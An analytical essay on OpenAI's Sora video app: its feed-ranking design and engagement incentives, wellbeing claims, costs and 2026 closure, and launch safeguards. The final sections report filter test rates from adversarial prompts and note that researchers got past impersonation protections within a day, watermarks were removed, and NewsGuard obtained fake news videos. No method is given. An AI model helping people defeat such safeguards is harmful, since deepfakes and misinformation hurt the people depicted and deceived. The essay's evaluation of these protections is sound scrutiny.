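The fullest public account of how the app chose clips is the version of its feed philosophy that OpenAI published in February 2026. Its list of signals doesn't include how long a person watches each clip. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the launch version, was glad not to find the exact movements and scroll times associated with TikTok, and hoped OpenAI would commit to never using them. OpenAI made no such commitment in the February version, and it introduced the list with "signals like", so the app may have used others.

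Most of the listed signals could be useful in a good feed or a bad one. A remix shows that a clip gave someone an idea, but a comment may only show that it irritated them. Views and follower counts favor clips and accounts that are already popular, which works against OpenAI's promise to put friends first. A user's ChatGPT history is the signal most likely to reveal long-term goals, since someone who has asked for a marathon training plan might well enjoy running videos. But the same history could show that someone is lonely or can't sleep, and a system built to get a response could use that too.

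OpenAI's published list of ranking signals doesn't include answers to the wellbeing polls. If the ranking system never received them, users' reports that the feed made them miserable would not have changed how it chose clips for others, though each unhappy user could adjust their own feed. OpenAI's engineers may have used the answers elsewhere, for instance to decide between two versions of the app, but the company didn't describe any such use. After the launch, it made one small improvement by adding users' requests to "see less content like this" to the published signals.

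OpenAI said the system used these signals to predict which clips a user might "like to see and riff off of". The company also reserved the right to remove low-quality clips made mainly as engagement bait. A company that cared only about viewing time would be unlikely to adopt that rule, although OpenAI didn't say how often it enforced the rule.

### The same three clips in two orders

A feed that favors remixes can look completely different from one that favors watching. Suppose any of three ten-second clips could appear first in a user's feed. The predictions here are invented, and the last column assumes that making a remix keeps the user in the app for another three minutes.

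| Clip | Expected seconds of watching | Chance of a remix | Expected seconds in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knife slicing glass strawberries, on a loop | 18 | 1% | 19.8 |
| A friend losing an argument with a cat | 9 | 8% | 23.4 |
| A stranger packaged as an action figure | 6 | 12% | 27.6 |

A system that predicts watch time ranks the strawberries first, then the cat, then the action figure, while one that predicts remixes reverses the order. The user watches the strawberry clip almost twice because it is hypnotic, but there isn't much to add to it. The action figure clip takes six seconds to understand, and anyone can put themselves in the box. The Sora team told Sequoia Capital that users had remixed a real clip of this kind thousands of times.

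As Gizmodo pointed out at the launch, people also spend time in the app when they create videos, and the last column includes that time. For the action figure, the expected total is 6 seconds of watching plus 12% of 180 seconds, or 27.6 seconds. For the strawberries, it is 19.8 seconds. So a system built to maximize total time in the app would rank these clips in the same order as one built to maximize remixes. OpenAI promised not to optimize for time spent "in feed", and it could have kept the literal terms of that promise while building an app that people found very hard to stop using.

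Spending three minutes on a joke for a friend is probably better for someone than spending them on strawberries, so OpenAI's choice was still an improvement. But making things can also become a habit. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that, for people who loved Sora, the real lure was "losing surprisingly large amounts of time making content". While clips were free, OpenAI paid for every one, so it had a good reason not to encourage this too much. If it had started selling extra clips at a profit, it would have earned more from people who couldn't stop making them. OpenAI blamed other apps' problems on how they made money, but its own plan could have created a similar problem among its most enthusiastic creators.

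### Controls, friends and limits for teenagers

The most unusual part of the design was steerable ranking, which let users type what they were in the mood for. Mowshowitz said he would love to have this on Instagram, and acknowledged that it was already more than Facebook, Instagram or TikTok offered. But he found no saved settings or permanent instructions, and no way to see what preferences the system had inferred. As far as he could tell, an instruction lasted only for the session, so a user who wanted to see less of something permanently would have had to repeat the request each time.

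He also doubted that OpenAI would keep developing the feature. He argued that technology companies believe users dislike options and don't know what they want. Netflix had dropped its star ratings, and TikTok had succeeded by tracking users' behavior and mostly ignoring their stated preferences. His one optimistic explanation was that filtering a feed in ordinary language had only recently become possible, and that OpenAI was better placed than most companies to do it.

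Dimson, who had worked on Instagram's early ranking systems, told Sequoia Capital about a problem there that explains the appeal of favoring friends by default, as Sora's feed does. When Instagram showed posts in chronological order, an account like National Geographic could post 20 times a day and bury a friend's one picture of a coffee. Ranking moved the friend's picture back up. Dimson said early tests clearly showed that with ranking, people saw more of what they cared about and posted more themselves.

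In Dimson's account, Instagram's feed began with good intentions and a sensible purpose, but things could go wrong later, as the app opened up to more posts from strangers and came under strong pressure to sell advertising. A company then has a natural incentive to optimize for "blind consumption", because that is how it makes money. His account supports OpenAI's claim that a ranked feed can be good for people, but it also supports the critics who expected Sora's feed to get worse.

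Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* reported that OpenAI employees had deliberately made Sora look familiar, and found that it closely resembled TikTok, Reels and YouTube Shorts. The Decoder argued that it shared their heavy personalization, emotional triggers and sharing tools, which are known to encourage addictive behavior. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, said that unlike them, Sora deliberately interrupted people. He mentioned an article about casinos, which have curved paths and no windows so that visitors never have to make a decision. After someone had watched a few videos on a subject, Sora might suggest making one, which interrupts the scrolling but also gives the user a reason to stay.

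OpenAI placed firmer limits on teenagers. By default, they could see only a certain number of clips a day, and OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says the app limited how long they could scroll continuously. Parents could change the scrolling limits or choose a non-personalized feed. The app did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults, and adults could not start conversations with teenagers.

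A hard limit is the clearest sign that a company will give up viewing time, because it applies even when the user wants to keep watching. OpenAI set one only for teenagers and gave adults reminders and suggestions. Many people would agree with limiting only teenagers, but OpenAI would have had little need for the limit if it had been confident that a feed built for creation wouldn't hold young people for too long.

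### What people watch and what they want

Altman told the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026 that he had used TikTok to study how it worked while he was preparing Sora. "I made myself get addicted to TikTok, because I wanted to just learn," he said, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI奥特曼自曝沉迷短视频* (2026), he planned to spend about ten minutes on the app before bed, but one night he scrolled for an hour, and one Saturday afternoon he lay on the sofa with it for three. He knew the habit was bad for him but enjoyed it in the moment. He cut back to five or ten minutes a night for a while, then deleted the app.

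A system that learns from viewing time would have counted that Saturday as a great success, though Altman, if asked, would have called it a mistake. Economists call evidence from what people do revealed preference, and evidence from what they say stated preference. The story makes his "trepidation" at the launch more believable, since he knew from experience what such a feed could do to a busy adult. It also makes the decision to build one harder to understand, unless he thought that a focus on creation would prevent the problem.

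In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found the same gap on a larger scale when they compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. They registered their study plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts it chose for them. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but may have increased content that agreed with what users already believed.

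*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports an even sharper difference among young adults. The feeds that participants curated for themselves overlapped less with a feed designed to maximize engagement than randomly ordered feeds did. The measure of overlap gave more weight to the top of each list.

This result is surprising because it means that people's choices match the engagement system's less closely than random choices would, so people tend to avoid the posts it promotes. For example, if the system puts five of 20 posts at the top, a random choice of five would include 1.25 of them on average. People whose own five include only one are below that average. The study also found that people's own feeds contained about as many views from across the political spectrum as the engagement feed did. This eases the concern about one-sided feeds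 that Milli and colleagues had raised, but doesn't settle it, because the two studies used different people and material.

Both studies were about news or political posts, while most of what people made with Sora was comic. The gap between what people respond to and what they say they want may be smaller for jokes, because few people regret laughing at a friend's video as much as they regret an hour of political anger. Still, the studies show that a company can't assume people want whatever they respond to, including the videos they remix. Sora's steerable ranking was its closest feature to the alternative the researchers tested, because it started from what people said they wanted.

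OpenAI could have tested whether steering worked by adapting an experiment from *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025). In that experiment, 141 people compared pairs of feeds made from their own Twitter timelines. One feed showed the top 20 posts according to Twitter's engagement ranking, and the other showed the top 20 according to a value that mattered to the participant. Participants then said which feed reflected that value more. OpenAI could have asked someone who had requested relaxing videos to pick the more relaxing of two feeds. This would have shown whether the controls had a noticeable effect, but not whether using them made people better off.

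### Learning from satisfaction six months later

Mowshowitz thought Altman's first principle combined two different things. A company can check after six months whether users are satisfied and close the app if they aren't, but optimizing the feed for that satisfaction is much harder. He told OpenAI that it had no "training signal worth a damn", and that the product would be radically different by the time it checked.

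When a ranking system predicts a 12% chance that a user will remix a clip, it receives the result within minutes, and it gets millions of such corrections a day. If it predicted satisfaction after six months, it would get one result per user. Someone who watches 50 clips a day sees about 9,000 in that time, and a single report that their life had improved wouldn't show which clips helped. The app would also have changed by then, so the report would describe an older version.

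In practice, OpenAI would have had to choose something it could measure sooner and hope it led to satisfaction later. Mowshowitz expected this substitute to replace satisfaction as the goal. He recalled that Elon Musk had once talked about maximizing "unregretted user minutes" on Twitter, and that the word "unregretted" had later disappeared.

Companies have better measures of satisfaction than viewing time. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video service that asks viewers whether they are satisfied with the video they just watched. Because the question interrupts them, it appears on only about 0.5% of views. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) reviews other recent work and notes that surveys can reveal interest that watch time, likes and shares miss. But few people answer surveys, and those who do may not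 be typical.

So Mowshowitz's objection is too strong if it means that a feed can learn only from clicks. But these surveys measure satisfaction with one video rather than the satisfaction with life that Altman had promised. He might have been satisfied with every video he watched that Saturday and still have regretted the afternoon.

OpenAI could have partly solved this problem by testing whole versions of the feed. It could have shown one random group a feed that favored remixes and another only friends' posts, then asked both groups six months later whether their lives were better. If 58% of one group and 49% of the other said yes, OpenAI would know which version to keep, even without knowing which clips had made the difference. This method is slow, allowing only two rounds a year, but it measures the outcome Altman said he cared about.

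Altman's promise depended on whether people's lives were better than they would have been without Sora, and users could only guess at that. The app was invitation-only at first, and people could sign up to be told when they could get in. OpenAI could also have admitted some of them at random and compared their wellbeing with that of the people still waiting. It doesn't seem to have published a test of either kind.

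### How people used the app

The best evidence for OpenAI's side is the early creation figures that Sahai gave Sequoia Capital. He said of users that "70 percent of the time they come back they're creating", which is a share of return visits, not the share of returning users who made videos.

The 70% figure seems to be a share of visits, which can differ greatly from a share of users. Suppose two of ten users open the app ten times a week and make something every time, while the other eight open it once and only watch. Creation would then take place on 20 of 28 visits, or 71%, although only 20% of the users were creators. The real split was surely less extreme, but the 70% is still not directly comparable to Thompson's 90/9/1 rule, which divides up users. It is fairer to compare his 1% of creators with the 30% of people who posted to the feed.

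Thompson changed his mind about the rule after the launch. In Stratechery, he asked how much of it was "a law of the universe" and how much was due to the difficulty of creating things. If filming and editing are so hard that only 1% of people make videos, that share should rise when people only have to type a sentence. The early figures fit that explanation, but they also fit the app's novelty, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published later figures that would distinguish the two explanations.

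Even a high rate of creation is weak evidence of how long people scrolled. Someone who spends two minutes making a clip and then watches other people's for half an hour counts as having created something on that visit. Time spent is a more direct measure, and outside estimates of it were low. According to the blogger Spencer Dailey, the analytics firm Sensor Tower said in early December that users averaged 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok. Another analytics firm, Similarweb, estimated that Sora had 750,000 daily users that month. Multiplying the two estimates gives roughly 160,000 hours a day, which is very little for a social network.

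These numbers suggest that Sora didn't hold people's attention very well, but they don't show whether OpenAI was trying to. An average of 13 minutes could come from a feed designed to get people to make a clip and leave, or from one designed to be addictive that people found boring. TikTok also had a much larger supply of videos and had spent years refining its ranking. The estimates do weaken the claim that Sora had become as addictive as its rivals, at least for the average user two months after launch.

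### The wellbeing polls and the closure

OpenAI appears never to have published results from its wellbeing polls. The feed philosophy it updated in February 2026 includes none, although the app was four months old by then and the company should have had plenty of responses. OpenAI also didn't explain what the polls asked, how often they appeared or how many people ignored them. Mowshowitz had wondered about this at the launch, and remarked that people tend to click straight through such checks before companies quietly remove them. Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the average user felt better, worse or about the same.

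OpenAI announced the closure almost exactly six months after the launch. The blogger Manton Reece noted the timing, quoted Altman's promise, and approved of OpenAI not dragging the experiment out. But Reece's reasons were that Sora was a distraction and too expensive to run, and Altman could have had both reasons even if every user had been delighted. According to Constantin's headline, OpenAI killed Sora because people couldn't stop scrolling, just as Altman had deleted TikTok, but according to the same article's summary, the app used too much computing power.

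Under the promise, OpenAI would also have had to try significant changes first. It added a video editor five days before the announcement, which would have been a strange response to bad news about users' wellbeing.

OpenAI might have kept quiet about a bad result because publishing it would have meant admitting that the app made people's lives worse. But in the April interview that iHeartMedia summarized, Altman was willing to discuss the bad incentives of merging Sora with ChatGPT. He could have mentioned the six-month promise then, and saying that OpenAI had kept it would have been good publicity.

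## Whether Sora funded OpenAI's research or drained it

OpenAI says it closed Sora to free up computing power, not because users regretted the time they had spent on the app. The closure therefore helps test Altman's funding argument, which holds only if the app earned more than it cost or attracted investors who would otherwise have stayed away. The app lost money, and the one large investment tied to it was never made. It is less clear that Sora took chips from scientific research, because OpenAI mostly wanted those chips for other products.

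### The Wall Street Journal's findings

The most detailed account of Sora's finances is *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), an investigation that The Wall Street Journal published five days after the closure announcement. It cited Similarweb estimates that Sora had roughly a million users worldwide at its peak, soon after the launch, and fewer than 500,000 in the following months. It also reported, based on one unnamed person, that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day.

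Jin and Toonkel didn't say whether they meant daily or weekly users. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treated the figures as daily, and so did Kotaku. They were probably right, because Similarweb's estimate for December was 750,000 daily users, which lies between the peak and the later low. A weekly count of 500,000 would also fit poorly with *Why Sora failed*, by the investment research firm Sacra, which estimated that about five million people used the app each month. That would require an average of at least about 1.2 million users a week, though the two figures may describe different months.

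The Journal also reported that Sora's researchers belonged to a world simulation team under Aditya Ramesh, which worked apart from the core group that built ChatGPT's language models. The team guarded its work so closely that some former employees called it a startup within a startup. The paper said an internal dashboard showed researchers elsewhere in OpenAI how many chips each group had. Some were surprised by how many Sora had, because video tools earned little and didn't improve the language models.

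These researchers essentially shared the critics' concern about diversion, but unlike the critics, they could see the numbers. Their surprise is therefore better evidence than the joke about curing cancer, although the Journal didn't report Sora's share. Other employees had different worries when OpenAI showed them the app in late September. Some thought a social app built around engagement would damage the company's brand, and others doubted that it was safe to let users generate videos, even with guardrails.

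The team's separation supports Altman's claim that Sora took few researchers away from AGI, since most language model researchers never worked on it. But the separation also suggests that the rest of the company learned little from the project.

### What a million dollars a day adds up to

The app was open for 208 days, from 30 September 2025 to 26 April 2026, so a steady loss of $1 million a day would total $208 million. With 500,000 daily users, the daily loss would be $2 per user, or about $60 a month, while ChatGPT's standard paid subscription cost $20 a month. At the peak of a million users, the daily loss would have been $1 per user.

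The total is accurate only if the loss was steady, which it probably wasn't. The Journal's source gave no dates, and it is unclear whether the figure included salaries or the cost of training Sora 2. Sacra estimated that OpenAI was spending far more, about $15 million a day on generating video alone. It assumed that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of chip time and cost about $1.30.

Sacra's daily total of $15 million looks much too high for the later months. At $1.30 per clip, it would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day, or 23 for each of 500,000 daily users, when a free account allowed only about five. A daily total of $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips, or one or two per user, which is believable.

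But the early weeks were probably more expensive. The Sora team had told Sequoia Capital that people were making almost seven million clips a day, which would have cost about $9 million a day at Sacra's price. The table shows how the total changes if that rate lasted for the first 30 days. It compares each total with $7.2 billion, 208 days' worth of the $12.7 billion in revenue OpenAI expected for 2025.

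| Assumption | Total over 208 days | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day throughout | $208 million | 3% |
| $9 million a day for 30 days, then $1 million | $448 million | 6% |
| Sacra's $15 million a day throughout | $3.1 billion | 43% |

The middle estimate is rough but seems the most realistic. All three percentages are probably somewhat high because OpenAI's revenue was growing.

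OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on computing in those months. Futurism reported that OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030, down from the $1.4 trillion it originally promised. Spread evenly over five years, $600 billion would be about $68 billion in 208 days, and Sora's $208 million would be 0.3% of that. Spending on this scale starts low and rises, so Sora's real share was larger, though still small unless Sacra is right.

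Sora's income is even harder to estimate. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, put the total at $2.1 million but gives little reason to trust the number. Most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscribers, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and their plans included much more than video. Someone paying $200 a month might have wanted longer clips, a better chatbot or both, so any figure for Sora's revenue depends on how much of each subscription OpenAI attributed to it.

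Sora clearly didn't fund research out of profit. But a loss of a few hundred million dollars was unlikely to slow OpenAI, which had just raised $110 billion, according to TheWrap.

### The cost in chips

The computing bill understates Sora's cost if OpenAI couldn't get more chips. A company that can rent as many chips as it likes loses only the rent. If it can't, the cost is the value of what those chips would have done elsewhere. Sacra's estimates imply about $2 per chip per hour, so $1 million a day would pay for roughly 21,000 chips running around the clock. In a hypothetical case where each chip could have earned $6 an hour running a coding tool, Sora's real cost would be three times its bill.

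By March 2026, according to Jin and Toonkel, OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a model code-named Spud and wanted Sora's chips for the coding and enterprise products that would run on it. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, reported that Altman told staff around the time of the closure that Spud had finished pretraining. So OpenAI didn't need Sora's chips for that stage. It may have used some for later training, but the plan in the Journal's report was mostly to use them to serve customers.

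This weakens the critics' claim that the videos were holding back science, since Sora competed for chips mainly with Codex. The critics' best support comes from Brockman's April interview with Kantrowitz. He named OpenAI's two top priorities as a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and said the company didn't have enough computing power even for those. As an example of what the GPT models could do, he described a physicist who had been stuck on a problem for some time and got a solution from one of them in 12 hours. If more chips meant more results like that, Sora's videos did hold back science, but nobody has shown that the chips would have gone to physics.

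Brockman also said that in about the middle of 2025, OpenAI became serious about making its coding tools work on messy, real-world software. The Sora team was building its app around the same time. OpenAI could do both because different people were involved, but chips and managers' attention were still limited. By April, Brockman thought OpenAI had caught up with its competitors in coding. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, Sora didn't do lasting damage to the coding work that replaced it.

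### Disney's billion dollars

Sora came closest to bringing in capital through a deal with Disney. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora videos, become a major customer of OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. If Sora lost $1 million a day, the investment would have covered its losses for almost three years.

The investment never went through, and no money changed hands, according to Axios. Heath called it a handshake deal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the arrangement was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) instead of a cash fee for the characters. OpenAI would therefore probably have paid for them partly with its own equity, which makes the deal look less like free money for research.

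Still, the sequence of events gives Altman's argument some support. Disney agreed to invest when Sora could use its characters and dropped the plan when Sora closed, so the app probably did attract the investment. OpenAI gave up that money when it closed Sora, but by then it could raise much larger sums without the app. The $110 billion in its recent round came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Disney's contribution would have added less than 1%.

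OpenAI ended the partnership abruptly. It was already piloting a business version of Sora, which Disney expected to use for marketing and special effects as early as that spring. The Journal reported that many Disney executives heard about the closure less than an hour before the public did. Altman later said he had warned both Bob Iger, who had just stepped down as Disney's chief executive, and his successor, Josh D'Amaro. Both accounts can be true, since Altman could have told those two before other executives found out. In April he said the companies were still looking for something to do together, although the Journal had described the relationship as effectively dormant.

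### Why OpenAI closed the app

About a week before the closure, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, warned staff at a company-wide meeting that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," as quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. She called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call" and wanted OpenAI to concentrate on productivity, especially for businesses. She didn't name Sora in that sentence, but the app was an obvious example.

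Seven weeks before the closure, Simo had praised Sora on a podcast for "really nailing creation" and hinted that its video generation would come to ChatGPT, according to Heath. OpenAI was still planning that move when it began looking for things to cut. The Sora team was about to start training a new model for ChatGPT video when the company worked out the cost and canceled the training. OpenAI then decided to drop video from its products.

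OpenAI was in a hurry mainly because of Anthropic, whose coding tool, Claude Code, had become popular with software engineers. OpenAI had fallen behind in selling AI to businesses. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company was putting its computing power where it would create the most long-term economic value. Sora, a free app for making joke videos, did very badly by that standard.

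OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. *So Long, Sora*, by Siegler, a technology writer who had enjoyed the app, argued that OpenAI couldn't justify the cost of the videos to Wall Street while promising a path to profit. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), in The Verge, described the company as in a frenzy to make a profit or at least lose less money. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* added that closing Sora would remove a category of copyright and safety risks before the offering. That is a plausible motive, but OpenAI didn't give it publicly.

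In *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, Tangermann read the Journal's report as showing that OpenAI closed the app because it needed chips, not because of its bills or legal problems. The need for chips is hard to separate from the bills, because OpenAI canceled the new video model after calculating what it would cost. But the chip shortage explains the timing better than the loss alone, since OpenAI had lost money on Sora for months and was planning to keep the technology.

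Altman gave a longer explanation in the *Relentless* interview in July. He said OpenAI had stopped Sora and its browser after a breakthrough in coding agents, according to the edited Chinese transcript by 闻乐 and 文婷 (2026), *奥特曼也逃不过刷TikTok上瘾，Sora背后最抓马的一段来了*. He said managers reach such decisions gradually, rather than in a single meeting, as they realize that the same chips and people could do more elsewhere. Staff accept the loss, he said, because they understand that resources have to go toward AGI. He also named chips as OpenAI's biggest bottleneck, followed by energy, whereas in October 2025 he had named electricity.

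A gradual realization is hard to reconcile with Simo's praise in early February, or with OpenAI's update to Sora's content rules the day before the announcement. Perhaps only a few people knew that Sora was in danger. Altman said the resources had to go toward AGI, while the spokeswoman said they would go where they created the most economic value. Coding agents fit both descriptions, so the decision doesn't show whether AGI or economic value mattered more to OpenAI.

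### Vindication or a failed bet

The closure supports part of the diversion argument, since OpenAI eventually agreed that its chips were better used elsewhere. Some of its researchers had apparently reached that view much earlier.

But if OpenAI really was allocating chips by long-term economic value, it would have kept Sora if the app had been profitable enough, however little it did for humanity. OpenAI also didn't give up everything that looked like a distraction. It was still testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and in early April Simo announced that the company was buying the talk show TBPN, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

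The closure gives less support to critics who thought the app was harmful. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*, also critical of the app, argues that OpenAI had good ethical reasons to shut Sora down but did so because it was expensive. If Axios is right about the legal risks, harm to other people may have influenced the decision indirectly, by making the app a liability to investors. That would be a reason to want strong copyright and safety laws, but not evidence that OpenAI had acted on its mission.

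A defender could say that the closure shows only that one bet failed, and that a company that never makes risky bets will miss some very good products. If OpenAI had seen, for example, a 10% chance that Sora would earn $5 billion and a 90% chance that it would lose $208 million, the average result would have been a gain of about $313 million. Launching would then have been sensible even though the app would probably fail.

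This defense is weak because Sora's main problem was predictable, since Altman had admitted within about a week that advertising couldn't cover the cost of the clips. More users also required more chips, which OpenAI couldn't easily get. Tangermann similarly warns other startups that a flood of users can be as dangerous as a lack of them. For Sora to make money, many people would have had to pay more for short comic videos than the videos cost to make, and OpenAI had little evidence that they would.

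The app's falling popularity shouldn't count for much in judging whether it fit the mission. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) reported that downloads had fallen 75% since October. The drop shows that the novelty wore off, but a popular Sora might have been worse for its users and would certainly have needed more chips.

### What survived

Altman told employees that the Sora team would move to longer-term projects such as robotics. Brockman said this work would continue Sora's research program, though he described robotics as still partly in the research phase. World simulation could help robots, because a robot that can predict what happens when it pushes a cup can compare several pushes before moving its arm. Sora 2 worked from written descriptions, whereas a robot needs a model that predicts the effects of its own movements.

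The choice is somewhat ironic because OpenAI had shut down its robotics work after GPT-3. It also shows that OpenAI saw some value in the video research. But OpenAI hasn't said that anything people made or shared in the app will help the robotics team. Canceling the model also hurt the research, since the team had said it needed another large leap before its simulators would be useful for science.

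Sora itself may also survive. In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Peebles and the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg were starting a company to train its own video models for filmmakers. According to a Chinese summary of a later report by The Information, OpenAI was discussing a deal with them in October that would let the startup adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it, and would give OpenAI shares in return.

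Peebles's history makes the plan less surprising. Meta tried to hire him in 2025, and OpenAI gave him a raise to keep him. Soon afterwards it gave him more responsibility for Sora, including the app, according to Jin and Toonkel. OpenAI may have backed the project partly to keep him, but he stayed only about another year.

The talks also revive the argument that Sora could fund OpenAI's research, though any money would come from the model rather than the social feed. If OpenAI received a hypothetical 10% stake in the startup, the startup would have to be worth about $2.1 billion for that stake to cover a $208 million loss. This isn't impossible. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described a quiet revival in AI video during the autumn, and Google had already been selling its Veo model to professional editors while OpenAI was promoting its social app.

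The model may not be worth much by now. When OpenAI announced the closure, the more advanced version, Sora 2 Pro, ranked 19th among video generators on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, well behind models from Google, xAI and several Chinese companies. Peebles and his colleagues could probably improve it if they got the weights, but in October the two sides hadn't agreed on that. By early December 2026, neither appeared to have announced a deal.

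## What the launch shows about safety and commerce inside OpenAI

Sora's launch is better evidence than its closure of how OpenAI weighs harm against growth. OpenAI closed the app for business reasons, but to launch it, the company had to decide which risks to deal with in advance and which to leave until people were using it. Critics thought OpenAI was in too much of a hurry, while OpenAI described a cautious release that it would correct as it learned.

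One launch can't settle whether OpenAI puts commerce ahead of safety, partly because outsiders see only the result. If safety staff had asked for ten protections and managers had approved eight, the app would have looked the same on 30 September as if the staff had asked for eight and got them all. Managers would have overruled the staff only in the first case. Outsiders also rarely hear about launches that a company delays for safety reasons, so the launches they know about are disproportionately ones that went badly.

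### The safeguards on day one

In its system card for Sora 2, OpenAI described filters at two stages. Before Sora generated a clip, software checked the user's request and rejected anything that seemed to break the rules. Afterwards, it scanned the frames and a transcript of the audio, with help from a model OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies. The company applied stricter thresholds to users who might be under 18 and tried to keep the public feed suitable for teenagers, whatever the viewer's age.

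OpenAI also tried to prevent unwanted deepfakes. At launch it restricted video uploads and photos of realistic people, and it intended the app to reject clips of any real person who hadn't made a cameo. In its launch-day safety post, OpenAI promised that people could see and delete any video containing their cameo, including other users' unpublished drafts, and could withdraw their permission. Every clip carried a visible watermark and hidden C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin.

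To test the filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to break the rules. It ran the prompts through a version of the model without refusals, then measured how much of the harmful output the filters caught and how much of the harmless output they let through.

| Category | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
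| Nudity or sex, with a person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Nudity or sex, without a likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Political persuasion that broke the rules | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

Making a filter stricter also makes it block more harmless clips. OpenAI's self-harm filter caught nearly everything but wrongly blocked more than 5% of harmless clips. A company that cared only about pleasing its users would probably not choose that setting. But self-harm may be harder to tell apart from innocent material, so the setting is only modest evidence of caution.

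Even a good filter misses many violations at Sora's scale. Suppose people made seven million clips a day and one request in 1,000 was for forbidden violence. At the rate in the table, the filter would miss 343 of those 7,000 clips every day. The true number could be much lower, because OpenAI rejected some requests before generation and its test prompts were deliberately difficult. But the company acknowledged in the system card that some violations would get through.

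A larger gap was that OpenAI published no test results for copyrighted characters, dead celebrities, sexual material without nudity, or invented news reports, though it may have tested these areas without reporting it. Much of the trouble that followed came from these four areas.

### What went wrong, and how fast OpenAI reacted

404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* reports that videos of Pikachu stealing from a pharmacy and SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler appeared within moments of opening the app. The characters appeared because OpenAI had chosen to allow copyrighted characters unless their owners objected, not because its filters had failed.

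The company reversed that policy within days. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised rights holders more control, similar to the consent rule for cameos. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the question at length before the launch but could now "do more than just theorize." He expected the company to make some missteps and fix them quickly.

OpenAI had also let people make videos of famous people who had died. On 16 October it paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from his estate. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the company cited "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but decided that families should ultimately have control. Four days later it announced an agreement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies. Clips of Cranston had broken OpenAI's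 existing rules because he is alive and hadn't agreed to appear.

Cranston's case is weaker evidence about priorities than the policy on characters, because a filter can fail even when a company has tried hard to make it work. OpenAI chose the policy on characters after long discussion, though not necessarily out of greed. Altman called the clips "interactive fan fiction" and wrote that many rights holders were excited about them, and there are good reasons to let people parody historical figures. But OpenAI could have asked the rights holders and families first, and it chose to wait for their complaints instead.

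OpenAI made the changes in a few days for characters, 16 days for King and 20 for Cranston. This is fast for a large company and fits OpenAI's claim that it learns from use. But according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI cracked down on clips of public figures only after an outcry from estates and the union.

A quick correction also has limits that don't apply to most software. If, hypothetically, a gap in the rules let users make 1,000 harmful clips a day and OpenAI closed it after 16 days, they would already have made 16,000. The company could delete the copies on its own servers, but not those that users had posted to TikTok or sent to friends.

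OpenAI later loosened some protections. At launch, people had to record their own cameos. By 23 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could make videos from photos of family and friends after confirming that they had those people's consent, so OpenAI relied on the uploader's word. It filtered these clips more strictly than cameos, and more strictly still if they showed children. OpenAI also weakened its promise about watermarks. At launch it said "all outputs" had visible ones, but in March it said only that "many" did, though clips made from photos of people would always have them when shared.

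### Public Citizen's demand for withdrawal

On 10 November 2025, six weeks after the launch, Public Citizen asked Altman to withdraw Sora 2 from the app, the website and the developer version. In *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), the group's technology policy advocate, J.B. Branch, accused OpenAI of a "consistent and dangerous pattern" of rushing unsafe or poorly protected products to market. Branch sent copies to congressional oversight committees and the Federal Trade Commission.

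Researchers got past Sora's protections against impersonation within 24 hours, and people could remove its watermarks in minutes. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 20 false claims and got convincing news-style videos for 16 of them. The test measured what a determined user could make rather than how often people made such videos. Its result also doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure of 95.5% for political persuasion, because a fake news report doesn't have to include an appeal to vote for or against anything.

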